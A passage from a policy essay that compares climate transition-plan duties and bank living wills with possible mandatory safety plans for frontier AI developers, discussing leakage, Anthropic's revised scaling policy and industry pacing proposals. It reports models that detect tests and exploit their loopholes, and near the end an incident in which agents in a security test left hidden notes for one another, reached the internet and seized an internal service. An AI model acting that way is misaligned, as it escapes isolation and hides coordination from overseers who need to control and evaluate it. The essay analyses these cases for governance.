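Supporters of conditional commitments answer that the threat of delay gives companies a reason to prepare. Anthropic said that its security and other teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next safety level. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible. But the threat works only if managers expect the company to carry it out, and Anthropic has since dropped its pledge. Stelling and colleagues add that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards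 instead of specifying them in advance, which leaves outsiders little to assess before the danger arrives.

### Bank plans that regulators can reject

American banking law shows that officials can check a conditional plan before its condition is met. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required the largest banks to write resolution plans, often called "living wills". Each plan explains how the bank could go through a quick, orderly bankruptcy without bringing down the financial system. The plan is conditional because it applies only if the bank fails, which may never happen.

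The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation review the plans. If they jointly find that a plan is not credible, the bank has to correct it. If it doesn't, the regulators can require it to hold more capital or restrict its growth and activities. If the bank still has no acceptable plan two years later, they can order it to sell parts of its business.

In April 2016, the regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banks: JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Bank of New York Mellon and State Street. One regulator also rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and the other rejected Morgan Stanley's. The five banks had until October to correct the deficiencies, and four did. In December, the regulators found that Wells Fargo had not fixed two of its three deficiencies, and barred it from setting up new international banking businesses or buying non-bank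 companies. They lifted the restrictions in April 2017, after the bank had corrected its plan.

The regulators could examine a bank's condition without waiting for it to fail. They could check whether it had enough cash in the subsidiaries that would need it, and whether its legal structure was simple enough to break up. A regulator of AI developers could similarly check whether a company can already isolate a training run from the internet, protect a model's weights from theft and stop a model that misbehaves. These checks would be useful even if no model had reached the threshold.

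The banking example doesn't prove that such plans work, because none of the eight banks has failed since, so their plans haven't been tested in a real failure. The regulators also had a long history of bank failures to draw on. Nobody has comparable experience of containing a catastrophically dangerous AI model, so an AI regulator would find it harder to judge whether a plan is credible.

### Dated milestones for safeguards

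A developer could combine the two forms by setting dates for its safeguards and a condition for releasing its models. The Carnegie Endowment already recommends that developers forecast when a dangerous capability will arrive and give their teams enough resources to be ready. If the developer in the biology example expected to reach its threshold in 2028, it could publish these milestones:

- By June 2027, it will store model weights so that no single employee can copy them.
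- By December 2027, it will show an outside tester that staff can stop any training run within 30 minutes.
- By March 2028, an outside team will spend 200 hours attacking the safeguards on its current model, and it will publish the result.

An auditor could check each of these on the stated date, just as the steelmaker's auditor could check whether a furnace had opened. If a model crossed the threshold early, the developer would have to wait until the safeguards were ready. If no model crossed it, the company would have paid for protections before it needed them, as a healthy bank must pay for preparations it may never use.

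Forecasts can easily be wrong. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and designated Astra as Critical less than seven months later, so an annual plan could have missed the whole interval. The deadline could instead depend on when a developer reaches a lower threshold. For example, a developer could have three months from its first High model to publish the standard that a Critical model must meet. OpenAI's deadline would have fallen in May, three months before it announced that Astra might be Critical. Outsiders could then have compared its new controls with that standard in August.

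OpenAI's framework uses similar reasoning for AI that speeds up AI research. The company expects to need significant progress on the safety and security work required for the Critical level by the time a model reaches the High level in that category, but it sets no date for that progress.

Milestones measure preparation, so a developer could meet all three in the example and still have a model that someone could trick into helping with a weapon. A company also cannot promise to solve a research problem by a given date, so for reliable refusals it could commit only to a stated amount of effort, such as a budget or number of tests. A developer that writes its own milestones may choose easy ones, so a regulator would need the power to reject a list that is too easy, as American bank regulators can reject a resolution plan.

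## Where the comparison between decarbonisation and AI risk holds and fails

An AI developer that set dates for its safeguards would have something close to a climate plan. Whether the law should require such a plan depends partly on how closely AI risk resembles emissions. Several writers have compared the two, mostly to argue that companies should disclose more about AI. A search of research papers and the web, but not news coverage, found no published proposal for a duty on AI developers modelled on the EU's transition plan duty.

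### Earlier uses of the climate parallel

The most detailed comparison is in *Unmitigated* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which studies what the world's largest companies disclose about AI risk. It covers the 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The researchers collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and looked for statements that recognised any of 24 kinds of AI risk. A language model sorted the passages, and a human reviewer checked the result for every company and every risk.

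Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. For the largest 1,000, the researchers estimate 62% (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). Companies that acknowledged risks tended to mention familiar ones. Among the 100 largest, 41% mentioned discrimination and 4% mentioned dangerous capabilities. None mentioned the risk that developers will race to release AI at the expense of safety. In an earlier survey by the same team, 272 experts had put dangerous capabilities and racing among the risks likely to cause the most severe harm by 2030.

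These figures are of little use for judging frontier developers. The sample leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek because they are not listed companies, and it includes mining and food companies that may have little AI risk to report. The top 100 included 13 developers of general-purpose models. Eleven of them acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only two acknowledged that a model might act against its developers' intentions. However, the study left out safety reports on individual models, where developers would often discuss that risk. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design, though the researchers say it did not influence the results.

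Saeri and colleagues also give a history of climate reporting. Companies first chose what to disclose, then researchers measured the disclosures systematically, then a common framework appeared, and finally governments made reporting mandatory and companies changed their behaviour. In this account, AI disclosure is at the start of the same sequence, and *Unmitigated* provides the systematic measurement.

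The dates don't fit this sequence well. The TCFD, an international task force on climate-related disclosures, published the common framework of 11 recommended disclosures in 2017. As an example of the measurement that came first, Saeri and colleagues cite *Automated Identification of Climate Risk Disclosures in Annual Corporate Reports* (Friederich, Kaack and colleagues, 2021), which covers 20 years of reports from 337 firms but appeared four years after the framework. CDP, which has collected companies' climate data since the early 2000s, would have been a better example. To show that mandates change behaviour, Saeri and colleagues cite the 8% cut in emissions that followed Britain's reporting rule, but that rule dates from 2013, four years before the framework.

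A legislator therefore does not have to wait for measurement and a framework before passing a law. California has already departed from that sequence by requiring safety frameworks while each developer still chooses its own tests. The history also covers only disclosure, so it offers no precedent for making a company carry out a plan.

Disclosure rules differ in whose risks a company must report. *Whose Risks Count* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) compared 1,901 incidents of harm from AI with the risks the companies involved had disclosed to American investors. Half were of a type that the company disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The filings had covered 67% of incidents in which a system malfunctioned or was attacked, but only 2% of those that damaged society more broadly, for example by weakening the news media. American law requires companies to disclose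 what matters to investors, so a company can leave out a harm that costs it nothing.

Allmendinger and colleagues argue that such harms will enter the record only if public authorities hold companies accountable for them or if companies report under "double materiality". This principle, used in EU sustainability reporting, requires a company to report its effects on other people as well as the risks to itself. The EU's reporting standards cover ten topics, including climate change, but none is specifically about AI.

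Dan Firger, who runs an advisory firm on climate finance and technology, draws nearly the opposite lesson in ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors*. He thinks climate reporting provoked a political backlash partly because it drifted beyond what mattered financially, and he wants to argue for managing AI risk on financial grounds. CIGI's *AI-Related Risk* (2023), an early proposal to bring AI into international sustainability reporting, likewise considers only financial risks to the company. It was written by people who worked for a firm that sells AI governance software. Firger's approach might win over more investors, but it would leave out many of the harms that Allmendinger and colleagues found missing, which are the main reason to have a law.

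Other writers use the parallel more loosely:

- *Expert Assessment* (2025) treats the failure of many voluntary climate commitments as a warning against relying on voluntary commitments for AI. That supports binding rules in general, but not plans in particular.
- *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) looks to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the climate treaties for lessons about cooperation between states.
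- Moreira Tomei and colleagues point out that owners of buildings in disaster-prone areas fitted new roofs when insurers raised their premiums, and hope that AI insurance will reward safeguards in the same way. But those owners were protecting themselves from harm, not ceasing to cause it.
- *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026) applies the CSDDD itself to AI companies, but only to their environmental footprint, such as the practices of the data centres they use.

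### The argument for copying the duty

Nobody seems to have made the argument for a plan duty in full, but it might run as follows. A legislature can reasonably require companies to plan cuts in their emissions and carry them out. AI risk resembles emissions in the respects that make that requirement reasonable. A legislature can therefore reasonably require AI developers to plan cuts in risk and carry them out.

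At least six respects seem to matter:

- The company controls a quantity that it can measure.
- There is a public goal, and the company's share of the effort follows from it.
- People know how to reduce the harm.
- The harm builds up gradually, which leaves time to correct a missed target.
- The company can publish its plan safely.
- Outsiders can check the plan and its results.

The argument can hold without a perfect match on all six points. But wherever the match fails, a legislator who copies the climate duty word for word will require companies to do something useless or impossible.

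### Measuring the risk

The hypothetical steelmaker can calculate most of its emissions from the fuel it burns. A tonne of CO2 has the same effect on warming whoever emits it, so governments can add companies' totals together and compare the sum with a global limit. The steelmaker has less control over its Scope 3 emissions and less reliable figures for them, but it measures them in the same unit.

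An AI developer has no such unit, as Firger admits despite favouring the comparison. In principle, a developer could multiply the probability of each kind of accident by the damage it would do. But as Saeri and colleagues note, many of these accidents have never happened, so nobody knows how often to expect them.

Expert opinion is a poor substitute for a measure of each developer's risk. Experts in one survey thought that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no further precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These estimates concern AI as a whole, so a regulator could not use them to decide whether one developer was more dangerous than another, or whether a developer had become safer since last year.

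Developers can measure the computing power they use for training, but cutting it by 35% would not make a model 35% less dangerous. A defender of the analogy would therefore propose partial measures, such as the share of attacks that safeguards block, the number of employees who can copy a model's weights, and the time staff need to stop a training run. They can add that difficulty in measuring a harm may be a reason to require a plan, as with bacteria in American meat plants.

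This is a good reply, but partial measures do not add up to a total, and a total is central to the climate plan. The developer could improve on all three measures and still increase the overall risk by training a much more capable model. A law could require progress on each measure, but not a 35% cut in the developer's risk.

### Deriving one company's share

The climate goal of net zero has a physical basis, because global temperatures will stabilise only when net CO2 emissions reach zero. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford Martin Principles for Climate-Conscious Investment* (2026) starts from this fact. But governments had to choose the temperature at which to stabilise. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent a career on climate change, says that many people came to see 1.5°C as a cliff edge, although scientists had described many separate thresholds at different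 temperatures.

There is less agreement on what the goal requires of a single company. Reisinger, Cowie and colleagues argue in *Science-based targets miss the mark* that generic targets reduce complicated findings to simple benchmarks, and that the richest countries and companies have used them to justify doing less than they could. Imperial College London's *Voluntary corporate emissions targets not enough to create real climate action* reports another objection, raised by Yann Robiou du Pont of Utrecht University, that judging companies only by their emissions cuts may make little sense for new green technology companies, whose own emissions rise as they grow. The Dutch appeal court's refusal to set a percentage for Shell reflects the same difficulty.

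A defender of the comparison could argue that if climate law can work without an agreed share for each company, AI law can too. NewClimate Institute treats net zero as a collective goal and would hold companies to the key changes their industry needs. A legislature could similarly list key changes for AI developers.

But disputes about climate shares take place within limits. The scenarios in the Shell case differ on how fast oil and gas should shrink, but not on whether they should. Disagreement about AI may extend to whether the danger is negligible or overwhelming. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls the world's frameworks for managing AI risk immature and notes that they have few quantitative benchmarks.

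A government could choose a limit anyway. Suppose it capped the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and allowed each of ten developers an equal share of about 0.1%. If nine kept to their share and the tenth ran a risk of 5%, the total would be about 5.9% (assuming the risks are independent), and almost all of it would come from one company. By contrast, a steelmaker that ignores its share of the global effort adds a few million tonnes to global emissions of tens of billions.

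Dividing up a global total therefore makes less sense for catastrophic AI risk than for emissions, even if somebody could measure the risk. A minimum standard that every developer has to meet would fit the problem better.

### Known remedies

The steelmaker can estimate what its investment will achieve before spending anything. Making a tonne of steel in the direct reduction plant emits 0.87 tonnes less CO2 than making it in a blast furnace, so producing 2 million tonnes a year this way avoids about 1.7 million tonnes of CO2. Other companies already run such plants.

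AI developers have lists of recommended practices. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to explain why it has adopted or rejected each control on a list, and a framework from the American standards agency NIST contains 72 categories of practice. But a company can't tell from either list how much a given practice lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported some action on AI risk, but they rarely linked an action to a particular risk.

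Some remedies for AI risk are well understood, including many ways of protecting model weights from theft. Others, such as making models reliably refuse harmful requests, are still research problems. A defender of the comparison can reply that Article 22 also expected some climate plans to rely on new technologies, and that a developer can always decline to train or release a model, a remedy it knows will work.

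An AI plan can't set a date for solving a research problem, but it can commit the developer to wait until it has a solution. Waiting is expensive, but the option makes the comparison with decarbonisation more plausible than it first appears.

### Time to correct a mistake

If the steelmaker's direct reduction plant opens two years late, about 3.5 million extra tonnes of CO2 enter the atmosphere. This does some harm, and much of the gas will stay there for centuries. But the company can make up for the delay by cutting emissions faster afterwards, and a regulator that notices the problem in 2030 can still intervene usefully. Crossing some climate thresholds may be irreversible, but one company's delay is very unlikely to decide whether the world crosses them.

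Some harms from AI also build up gradually, including fraud and people's dependence on chatbots, but the catastrophes that safety frameworks address might happen suddenly. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer can improve its security the next day, but it cannot undo the theft. A fine at the end of the year would come too late to prevent it.

AI also changes faster than heavy industry. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may let the harm happen first. Climate scientists spent decades building a consensus, and *Notes from the other existential risk* doubts that people working on AI safety will have as long.

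A defender could say that sudden harm makes planning more important, because the company will have no second chance. Governments require banks to plan for their own collapse for much the same reason. This reply is convincing, but it means that a legislator should not copy Article 22's annual timetable, because an AI developer would have to show that its safeguards worked before it took a dangerous step. Developers can act before the evidence is conclusive. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several released models with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

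### Publishing the plan

A published climate plan may tell competitors when a steelmaker will start selling cleaner steel, but that information probably wouldn't help anyone hurt the public. Publishing a complete AI plan could be more dangerous, because it might reveal the questions used to test whether a model can help build weapons, or the weak points in a developer's security.

Saeri and colleagues reply that a company can acknowledge a risk without describing its defences. American listed companies already have to disclose how they manage cybersecurity risk, but they don't have to include details that would help attackers. The researchers suggest that companies report sensitive details to regulators in confidence, in addition to reporting publicly, because outsiders can compare companies only through public reports.

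The EU's Code of Practice and the redacted audit reports in Illinois are already versions of this compromise, so the analogy largely holds on this point. But the more an AI developer withholds, the more the public has to trust whoever reads the complete version, whereas the steelmaker can publish most of what matters in its plan.

### Checking the plan

An auditor can compare the steelmaker's reported emissions with its fuel bills, and a journalist can photograph the site where the new furnace should be. Outsiders can check much less if the company publishes only a distant target. CFA Institute's *A New Focus for Investor Climate Commitments* cites a 2024 finding by the Transition Pathway Initiative that only 5% of the companies it reviewed in high-emitting sectors had quantified their strategy for cutting emissions.

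Outsiders need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and access may not be enough. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

Climate and pollution regulators have faced a similar problem. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road. A defender of the comparison might conclude that AI regulators should also monitor models in ordinary use.

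AI models should be monitored in use, but that monitoring begins only when a model is already in a position to do harm. A few extra months of fumes from diesel cars that cheat emissions tests do limited damage, while a model that hides its ability to attack computer networks could do far more in that time. Volkswagen's engineers also knew that their software cheated the tests, so investigators could question them and read their emails. If a model learns to behave differently under test, its developer may not know.

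Outsiders can still verify a developer's preparations, such as its protection of the model's weights, much as they can inspect a half-built furnace. The comparison is much weaker for the claim that matters most to the public, that the model is safe.

### Where AI may be easier

A regulator of AI plans would have far fewer documents to read. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated a frontier safety framework, according to Bengio and colleagues, whereas even the narrowed CSDDD covers about 2,900 companies in industries from banking to steel. The staff of a small office could understand every framework in detail.

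Important decisions about AI are also easier to identify. A steelworks emits CO2 continuously, so there is no obvious time to inspect it. An AI developer decides to begin a large training run, to start using the model internally and to release it, and a law can require a check before each step. The steps are not perfectly distinct, because developers keep modifying models after release, but they give a regulator more obvious times to intervene than a steelworks does.

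Developers also have existing documents to build on. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), an online comparison, compares their commitments in areas such as security and governance. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes companies as moving from general principles towards specific requirements for testing and release. A legislature would not have to design the plan from scratch, but the low scores that SaferAI gave the existing frameworks suggest that it should not simply adopt them.

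A plan may also require less of an AI developer than of an oil company. To fit a 1.5°C pathway, an oil company generally has to sell less of its main product, whereas an AI developer can keep selling its model once adequate safeguards are in place. *Notes from the other existential risk* argues, by contrast, that restraint is harder to defend for AI than it ever was for fossil fuels, because AI promises benefits, such as a cure for cancer, that fossil fuels did not. But fossil fuels brought heating, transport and most of the world's electricity, so climate campaigners were also asking people to give up something valuable.

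The number of developers may not stay small. *Notes from the other existential risk* quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, who argue that controlling which systems companies develop becomes less feasible as more companies are able to develop them. They recommend also preparing society for harm that isn't prevented, as climate policy came to do with flood defences and other forms of adaptation. A law requiring plans from a dozen developers would do little about a dangerous model from a developer it did not cover.

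## Competition between firms and countries as an objection to mandatory plans

Opponents say mandatory plans raise costs for the companies they cover, so customers and investment move to competitors that aren't covered, and the harm moves there too.

### Leakage as a ratio

Economists call this effect leakage and express it as a ratio:

L = harm added elsewhere ÷ harm avoided at the regulated company

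If L is 0, the public gets the whole benefit of the company's improvement. If L is 1, the public gets none of it, and if L is above 1, the duty does more harm than good.

Suppose the hypothetical steelmaker builds both new plants but has to raise prices to pay for them, and loses half a million tonnes of blast furnace sales to a foreign competitor. Its emissions fall by 4.56 million tonnes of CO2, from 9.36 million to 4.80 million. If the competitor uses similar furnaces, its emissions rise by 1.17 million tonnes, so leakage is about 26% of the cut. Global emissions still fall by 3.39 million tonnes.

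Now suppose the steelmaker builds nothing and closes 1 million tonnes of blast furnace capacity because it can't afford to comply. This avoids 2.34 million tonnes of CO2. If a competitor replaces all that steel using old furnaces that emit 3 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel, leakage is 128% and global emissions rise. The strength of the objection depends on how many customers switch to a competitor and how much dirtier that competitor is. The Dutch appeal court thought leakage from Shell's resale business would be close to 100%.

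Measured carbon leakage has usually been much lower. Branger and Quirion reviewed 25 modelling studies in 2014 and found a mean estimate of 14% for climate policies without a charge on imports. In *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (2025), Colmer, Martin and colleagues used company records to compare French manufacturers in the EU's carbon market with similar ones outside it. The regulated companies cut emissions by 14–16% with no detectable loss of business, and there was no sign that they had shifted dirty production to unregulated companies or countries.

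That result comes from the carbon market's early years, when permits were cheap and the EU gave many of them away to industries exposed to foreign competition. The EU is now withdrawing free permits and charging importers of steel and some other goods for the carbon emitted in making them, so leakage could rise or fall. Unlike a carbon price, a duty to write a plan costs too little to make a steelmaker move abroad. Leakage would mainly be a concern if the company also had to carry the plan out.

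### How a common duty can protect the careful company

Supporters of mandatory plans use competition as an argument for them. Suppose cleaner production adds €60 to the cost of a tonne of steel, and customers will switch suppliers to save €40. A steelmaker that invests alone loses its customers. If every company selling in the same market has to make a similar investment, they all raise prices and the steelmaker keeps its sales.

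Frank Bold's *Final Omnibus 1 Agreement* says that due diligence under the CSDDD sets a common standard for all companies active in the EU market and stops American and Chinese companies from undercutting that standard. It also describes the deleted climate duty as key to a level playing field.

The argument is limited because a common duty in Europe does not protect the steelmaker's exports to countries without one, and because the duty equalises costs only if it requires similar things of every company. Article 22 let companies propose their own targets, so a competitor with an undemanding plan might still have had lower costs. The problem is greater under California's SB 53, which holds AI developers to their own promises, so a careful developer that makes strict promises has to do more than a careless one that makes vague promises.

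### American pressure over the CSDDD's reach

The original CSDDD also covered foreign companies with enough turnover inside the EU. This limited leakage, because an American oil company could not escape the duty by being based in Texas. It also gave foreign companies and governments a reason to fight the law.

SOMO's *The secretive cabal of US polluters* describes leaked documents from the Competitiveness Roundtable, a group of eleven companies that had met weekly since at least March 2025. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that campaigns for stricter corporate rules, names ExxonMobil, Chevron and TotalEnergies among the members. The group wanted the US government to treat the CSDDD as a barrier to a trade deal, and discussed having the law weakened as "a concession in negotiations on tariffs". Chevron and ExxonMobil were to mobilise other countries with "minimal US visibility".

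Qatar's energy minister wrote to the European Commission in May 2025, threatening to cut off liquefied natural gas (LNG) supplies unless the EU changed the directive. Qatar supplied 12.1% of the EU's LNG imports in 2024, according to S&P Global's *Qatar threatens to cut off EU LNG supply amid sustainability policy concerns* (2025).

SOMO reports that the EU, in its August trade statement with the United States, committed to proposing changes on civil liability, climate transition plans and the directive's reach outside Europe. According to ESG Dive, the EU also promised American companies more flexibility under its carbon charge on imports, even though the charge exists to prevent leakage. *Big Oil turns to Trump to dilute CSDDD* (The Good Lobby, 2025), citing a Reuters investigation, reports that in September ExxonMobil was still asking the US administration to help get the directive revoked,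 arguing that it would drive businesses out of Europe.

On 22 October, the American and Qatari energy ministers wrote to EU leaders asking the EU to repeal the directive or reconsider four of its articles, which cover foreign companies, transition plans, penalties and civil liability (U.S. Department of Energy, *U.S. Energy Secretary and Qatari Energy Minister Send Letter to EU*, 2025). They warned of higher energy prices and less investment but gave no estimate of either.

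The request about foreign companies is hard to reconcile with a concern about European competitiveness. If the EU had exempted them and kept the other duties, its own companies would have faced costs that American competitors in the same market avoided. The ministers had a fairer complaint about Article 22, which did not limit a foreign company's plan to its European business. A company with 5% of its sales in Europe would have had to plan for the other 95% as well, and might reasonably have preferred to leave the European market.

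The EU eventually deleted the plan duty for all companies, but its remaining rules still cover foreign companies with enough European turnover. The leaked documents show what the Roundtable wanted and how it planned to get it, but they are weaker evidence that it caused the result, since many European politicians and companies wanted the same thing. The American oil lobby was still pressing for further cuts in January 2026, according to DeSmog's *Top U.S. Oil Lobby API Targets Landmark EU Climate Law* (2026).

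### Whether AI risk would leak more or less

When a customer leaves a steelmaker for a competitor, the competitor's emissions rise by roughly the amount needed to make that customer's steel. Leakage could be much higher for AI, because the money from a customer who switches developers may help a competitor train a more dangerous model sooner.

Suppose a careful developer has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe next year, and a mandatory plan would reduce that to 0.2%. The requirement delays the developer's next model, and some of its customers move to a competitor that the rule doesn't cover. The competitor then progresses faster, which raises its risk from 1% to 1.6%. The rule has avoided 0.3 percentage points of risk and added 0.6, so leakage (added risk as a share of avoided risk) is 200%. Nobody can measure these probabilities, but in this example a rise of only 0.3 points in the competitor's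 risk would cancel the benefit.

Other features of the industry should reduce leakage. Few companies can build frontier models, and Alberto says in the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress. If a law covers both, a customer who wants the best model has to buy from a regulated company. Developers also depend on the same advanced chips, which governments can restrict. In a paper on competition with China, Anthropic says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, partly because of American export controls. Anthropic benefits commercially when Chinese competitors cannot buy chips, but a shortage of chips would limit how much activity could move to those competitors.

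Access to large markets also gives regulators leverage, since developers outside Europe or California still want to sell there. But this leverage is weak for models that anyone can download and run. It also depends on which side needs the other more, as Qatar's threat over gas illustrated. A government that relied on one developer's model might hesitate to ban it.

How much mandatory plans would help uncovered developers overtake the leaders depends largely on how far behind they are. If the nearest is a year behind and the plans delay the leaders once by three months, the leaders stay nine months ahead. If the plans delay each annual model by another three months, the lead could disappear in four years. Customers may also switch to a cheaper competitor before it catches up. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that many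 users have moved to cheaper Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

Leakage can also be negative. If a regulated developer finds and publishes a cheap way to stop models from helping with weapons, competitors that the rule doesn't cover may adopt it. Their models would then cause less harm too, so the ratio would be below zero.

### Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the company's 2023 commitment to pause if its safety procedures fell behind.

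The new policy justifies the change with a version of the leakage objection. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen but calls it likely enough to prepare for.

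Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, if a model could significantly help an expert team make a new kind of biological weapon, the industry-wide recommendation is that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal it. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses, and to advise governments on detecting and responding to such threats. Anthropic says it cannot follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

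An appendix makes some commitments depend on competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, if necessary, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk | Yes, if necessary, until it does so |
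| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The appendix does not commit Anthropic to delay when it is level with a competitor that has weak safeguards, which is the situation the leakage objection is about. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment in the second row. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not give outsiders a commitment they can enforce.

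Anthropic dropped its pledge in anticipation of what competitors might do, while OpenAI's equivalent clause applies only after a competitor has released a dangerous model. Under both policies, a developer's obligations depend on how its least careful competitor behaves.

In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and said Anthropic could have stated the condition from the start. That is a fair criticism of the earlier policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive defended the change to TIME by saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". But if every developer reasons this way, they may all end up with weaker safeguards than they would have accepted under a common rule.

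The collective action problem is therefore a good reason to doubt voluntary pledges, but not to oppose a duty that covers every leading developer. Anthropic draws a similar conclusion in its policy, which says that third parties should probably decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether each case is adequate.

### The September calls for a slower pace

Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the hack of Hugging Face suggested that a more capable group of models with similar faults could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He did not propose to halt training, but wanted companies to take enough time to make models safe and let outsiders confirm it. His plan has three steps:

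- **Embedded evaluators.** Each developer gives an outside team ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone and asked governments to require it of others.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Their developers agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

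The first step makes the others more credible, because a company is more likely to slow down if it can confirm that its competitors are too. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, and OpenAI agreed to admit evaluators, according to Alberto. President Trump rejected a slowdown.

Companies that jointly agree to hold back a product may break competition law, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that the plan would protect large developers from new ones that cannot afford to comply. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. This arrangement raises the same doubt about independence as the use of auditors in Illinois. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the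 Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questions whether the industry should regulate itself, particularly as he thinks Anthropic is winning the race. These critics give good reasons for officials to set the limits, but a rule can still be right if a company benefits from it.

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. The accord calls for developers to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. It names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that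 the accord is not legally enforceable, though its measures could later become law.

The accord may spread good practice among its signatories, but it does little about leakage, because a company can ignore it without a legal penalty and it does not limit the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

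### The remedies each side proposes

Opponents of the CSDDD wanted repeal, or a narrower law that left foreign companies alone. Supporters of common rules prefer to make compliance a condition of selling in a market. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, Amodei likewise favours regulating every American frontier developer, because regulation also covers companies unwilling to cooperate. He had already argued in June that the government should be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

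Size thresholds address the complaint about small companies. Anthropic wants regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, and the revenue threshold in the American state laws has that effect. But a well-funded start-up could train a dangerous model before it reached the threshold. The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold, so it avoids this gap but places heavier duties on some young companies.

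Companies that sell in several countries also fear having to meet conflicting rules. One remedy is mutual recognition, in which each country accepts compliance with another's equivalent law. The EU's carbon charge on imports has a related feature, which lets importers deduct a carbon price already paid abroad. Anthropic asks countries to harmonise their rules for AI, including their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom. Without agreed minimum standards, mutual recognition would let developers comply with only the weakest law.

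An international agreement could cover developers beyond the reach of any single market's rules. Amodei's plan puts such an agreement last, after coordination among democracies. *China Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, compared that coordination among democracies to a club that had written its rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware. But the newspaper also called for China and the United States to cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone, and pointed to a planned dialogue on AI safety. The two countries would still have to agree on how to check each other's developers, which is difficult because a secret training run is far harder for inspectors to find than a steelworks.

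## How a plan duty for frontier AI developers could be written

A duty that covered every leading developer would ease the problem of competition, but legislators would still have to write it. No draft has been published, so the provisions suggested here, the three models of the duty and the outcomes in the test cases are illustrative. They draw on climate law, existing AI laws and proposals that developers made in late 2026, many of them in response to one incident.

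### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI tests how well its models can find and exploit security flaws. It runs these tests on isolated virtual computers, with some safeguards switched off so that the results show what a model can really do. Many copies of the model, called agents, work at the same time, each on its own task.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an accompanying technical report describe how the isolation failed. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software. Some had reached the internet by 26 May, and an internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff, who traced the activity to a security test. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

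On 5 July another alert led staff to discover that agents had taken control of the internal service. Staff took the service offline, fixed the flaws they knew about and resumed security testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for the response did not yet know about the agents' message board.

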